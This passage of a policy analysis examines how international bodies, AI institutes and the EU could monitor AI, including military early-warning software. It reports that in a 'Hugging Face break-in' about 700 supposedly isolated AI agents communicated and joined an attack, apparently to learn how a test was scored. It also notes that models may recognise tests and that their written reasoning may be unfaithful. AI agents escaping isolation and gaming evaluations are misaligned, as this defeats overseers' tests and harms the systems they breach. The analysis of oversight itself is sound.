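The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN Panel and covers less ground. It began at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, both led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who now also co-chairs the UN Panel. According to the Social Science Research Council (2025), 30 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser to the first edition, and 100 experts contributed. China nominated one of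 the advisers. The experts had full discretion over the content.

That report covers the risks of general-purpose AI and, like the Panel, relies on other people's evidence. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) observed in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that the report's interim version had no way to take in classified or proprietary data. It could therefore summarise published research on a model but not what the developer or an army knew about it.

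National AI institutes test models themselves. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU formed an international network of these institutes. The United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore belong to it, but China was not a founding member. In the network's first joint exercise, members tested an openly released model from Meta and found that small differences in method could change the results. A second exercise, led by Singapore, tested two open models in ten languages, and a third in 2025 tested AI agents. These exercises come closest to the shared test rules that a monitoring body would need. Late in 2025 the network changed its name to refer to measurement and evaluation instead of safety.

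Some institutes test models before their public release. In late 2024, for example, the American and British institutes jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The testing relied on voluntary agreements, so the companies decided how much access to give.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require access to a general-purpose model on the European market whether or not the company consents, including to its source code if necessary, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now use these powers, restrict a model's sale and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

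This power has two gaps. The Act exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts some research, and The Next Web reports that some lawyers argue this covers internal tests such as those that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Reuters reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which may soon test that argument.

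| Body | Members | Access to models | Output and speed | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | 40 experts from all regions | None of its own | A report each year, and briefs within months | Excluded |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts, with advisers from 30 countries | None of its own | About one edition a year | Not a main subject |
| Network of AI institutes | At first, nine countries and the EU | Open models in joint tests; unreleased ones for some members, by agreement | Occasional joint exercises | Not part of the exercises described above |
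| European Commission | An EU institution | Can require it by law | Evaluations as needed | Excluded if the use is only military |

The bodies with the widest membership have the least access. The European Commission has the most, but neither the United States nor China had a say in setting it up, and either could dismiss an unwelcome finding as disguised European regulation.

### What outside investigators obtained from OpenAI

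The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in shows that outsiders can sometimes learn why AI agents acted as they did. METR, the testing organisation described in the previous section, published a short independent investigation in August 2026, within weeks of the event. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to want mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

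To count the agents and judge their reasons, METR must have seen detailed records of what they did and wrote. A company's press statement would hardly have been enough. In the alert case, the equivalent would be the software's log.

The findings then reached an international body that had no access itself. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* drew on METR's investigation, disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, and wider research. States might accept a similar division of labour for military incidents. A small group trusted by the state involved would examine the records, and a larger body would compare the group's published findings with those from other countries. The Panel argues for pooling evidence because no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to notice every pattern. This applies even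 more to needless alerts, because each military knows only about its own.

However, the inquiry has serious limits as a precedent for a crisis. OpenAI needs the trust of customers and regulators, and another company had also witnessed the incident. A defence ministry has stronger reasons for secrecy, and nobody outside it would hold a second set of records. The inquiry also didn't have to explain a duty officer's decision. In the alert case, the log would record what the software recommended, but not whether the officer checked the recommendation or approved it out of habit.

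The reasons the machine gives may also be wrong. The Panel's first report calls written reasoning a promising way to detect hidden behaviour, but only if that reasoning faithfully reflects what the model is doing. An investigator who reads that a system recommended an alert because of "unusual radar activity" would still have to rerun the system without that activity in its input to see whether the recommendation changed.

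People can also disagree about what the records mean. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the Panel treated the break-in mainly as a fault in the models and gave too little attention to the company's oversight. The criticism is only partly fair, because the Panel acknowledged that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity. But a similar dispute would probably follow a needless alert, with one government blaming the software and its rival blaming the commanders who had connected that software to missile crews. Both could be right, and the rival would judge how dangerous the first government is by the explanation it found more important.

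### Speed, credibility and political support

A monitoring body has to publish its findings before they go out of date, and governments have to believe it. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by Tony Oweke for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a conflict between two ways of earning that belief. Scientists are credible when they are free to report things governments dislike, but governments more readily accept a body that responds to their priorities and gives them some part in its work.

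The IPCC handles this by giving governments a formal role. They help set the questions and review the drafts, and representatives of 195 states approve the summary line by line. This makes the result hard for a government to disown, but an assessment takes six to seven years. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows more than a thousandfold in six years, so an assessment of AI's abilities that took that long would be out of date by the time it was published.

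Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council, writes that these countries wanted governments to be able to give the UN Panel some guidance. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for political influence. All sides wanted to protect the Panel from technology companies, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large American ones. Because governments couldn't agree on detailed rules, they adopted a vague resolution that doesn't say how the Panel should settle its procedures. The Panel's briefs, which are its fastest output, also get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, which makes them the easiest to attack.

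Before the Panel existed, Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single institution could be fast, inclusive and rigorous at once, and they recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with governments deeply involved. A separate body led by scientists would publish a narrower one every year on the risks of advanced AI. They named the network of AI institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council as possible hosts, each with drawbacks. They warned that a scientist-led process inside the UN might weaken the message on risk without gaining the political support that government involvement brings.

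The UN created roughly what they had warned against, and so far they have been half right. The message on risk has not become weak. The September press release states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which a committee of governments would probably have softened. But the Panel lacks the support of the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. An IPCC-style process probably would not have won that support either, because the United States objected to any UN role in governing AI.

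Critics have also found political choices in the Panel's supposedly neutral language. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the first report's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. Earlier definitions from the OECD and the EU moved toward the same omission. This omission matters in practice when people and machines make decisions together. If a form for reporting needless alerts had a box for the software's error but none for the training course, the display or the order that let the software act, it would produce misleading statistics.

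A crisis body might combine the two approaches by separating methods from results. Governments could do the slow work of approving the test rules line by line before a crisis, and the scientists could then test new models as they came out and publish each result without further approval. A government that had approved the rules would find it awkward to reject a finding only because it was unwelcome. Governments would still have to revisit the rules regularly, as tests become too easy or models learn to recognise them.

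### Talks on military AI

The UN's process on military AI has so far produced more discussion than information. A December 2024 resolution asked the Secretary-General to gather states' views, and only Russia and North Korea voted against it. A follow-up in 2025 arranged informal exchanges in Geneva for 2026. The General Assembly also adopted its first resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control in 2025, but the United States and Russia voted against it. None of these resolutions requires states to report which AI systems they use.

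Talks on autonomous weapons began earlier but have not gone much further. States have formally discussed these weapons in Geneva for about a decade. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. On 24 November 2026, he was still urging them to start negotiating one, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. Such a treaty would mainly cover weapons that select and attack targets themselves, and might not cover software that only advises an officer.

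A series of summits on responsible military AI has tried a looser approach, asking governments to endorse a non-binding text. Support from the two leading powers has shrunk with each summit.

| Summit | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | A call to action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | A blueprint for action, endorsed by about 60 states | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
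| A Coruña, 2026 | A set of principles, endorsed by 35 of the 85 states attending | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The most direct agreement between the two came outside these meetings. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was progress, because China had been reluctant to discuss nuclear matters with the United States and had suspended arms control talks that July. But the statement doesn't define control or provide any way to check that people keep it.

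The Lima statement would also have done nothing in the alert case, because nobody used a nuclear weapon and a person approved the alert. An officer who accepts a machine's recommendation within seconds still has control in the statement's narrow sense. The Seoul blueprint goes further and calls for human control over actions critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use. That would bring warning software and intelligence summaries into the discussion, but China did not endorse the blueprint.

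Guterres is also concerned about more than the final decision. He told the Security Council that combining AI with nuclear command, control and communications was a recipe for catastrophe. Taken literally, this would rule out AI in early warning, whereas the Lima statement leaves each country free to use it there. A monitoring body would need states to agree on which parts of the chain from sensor to order it should ask about, and they currently don't agree.

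### Who wants what

UN Secretary-General Guterres made the most ambitious proposal of late 2026. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that this should include independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

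The call for openness about near misses comes closest to what a crisis body needs, since a needless alert that harms nobody is a near miss. But Guterres was speaking about AI in general, and a framework built on the Panel and the Dialogue would, like them, be limited to non-military uses. The timetable is also very short. The scientists who designed the test-ban network had 20 years, although they had to build instruments as well as agree on rules. Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to take up the proposal.

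Many governments at the Barbados summit had other priorities. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed shared regional pools of chips, and the summit's closing text included a call for governments and investors to put more money into AI capacity in poorer countries. A monitoring body that offered these countries training and access to computing would probably get more of them to join. Their membership would help the body look neutral, but would not give it access to American or Chinese command centres.

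India has taken a position that could suit such a body. Its UN ambassador, Harish Parvathaneni, said AI tools and satellite imagery could help the UN anticipate crises and respond better, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026). States can more easily accept the UN using AI to watch for conflict than monitoring their AI systems.

The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The shared alerts could still be useful practice in reporting failures before anyone asks armies to do the same.

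The United States objects more to who would be in charge of measuring AI than to the measurement itself. When the Assembly voted on the Panel, the American diplomat Lauren Lovelace said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian states might influence, but offered support for "like-minded nations working together". At home, the government has relied on companies' own commitments. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes an agreement that President Donald Trump reached with technology executives in September as mainly self-regulation. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed under it to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. American officials therefore accept outside examination of AI developers, as long as Washington has a say in who does it.

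China is friendlier to the UN. It voted for the Panel, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. It has been much less willing to endorse detailed texts on military AI, and supporting a panel that is not allowed to examine armed forces requires little concession from it. Russia also voted for the civilian Panel, but it voted against both the first resolution on military AI and the one on nuclear command.

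These positions leave little room for an international inspectorate, but they don't exclude every form of monitoring. The United States and China both let their experts sit on scientific panels, and their presidents agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons without the UN. The two countries might therefore accept joint work on test rules for civilian models, followed by private exchanges about false alarms. A wider UN body could publish the test results and general findings on human error, while the exchanges about false alarms stayed between the two militaries, as the naval reviews did during the Cold War. Smaller states would get less information and would have to trust that the two powers had told each other the truth.
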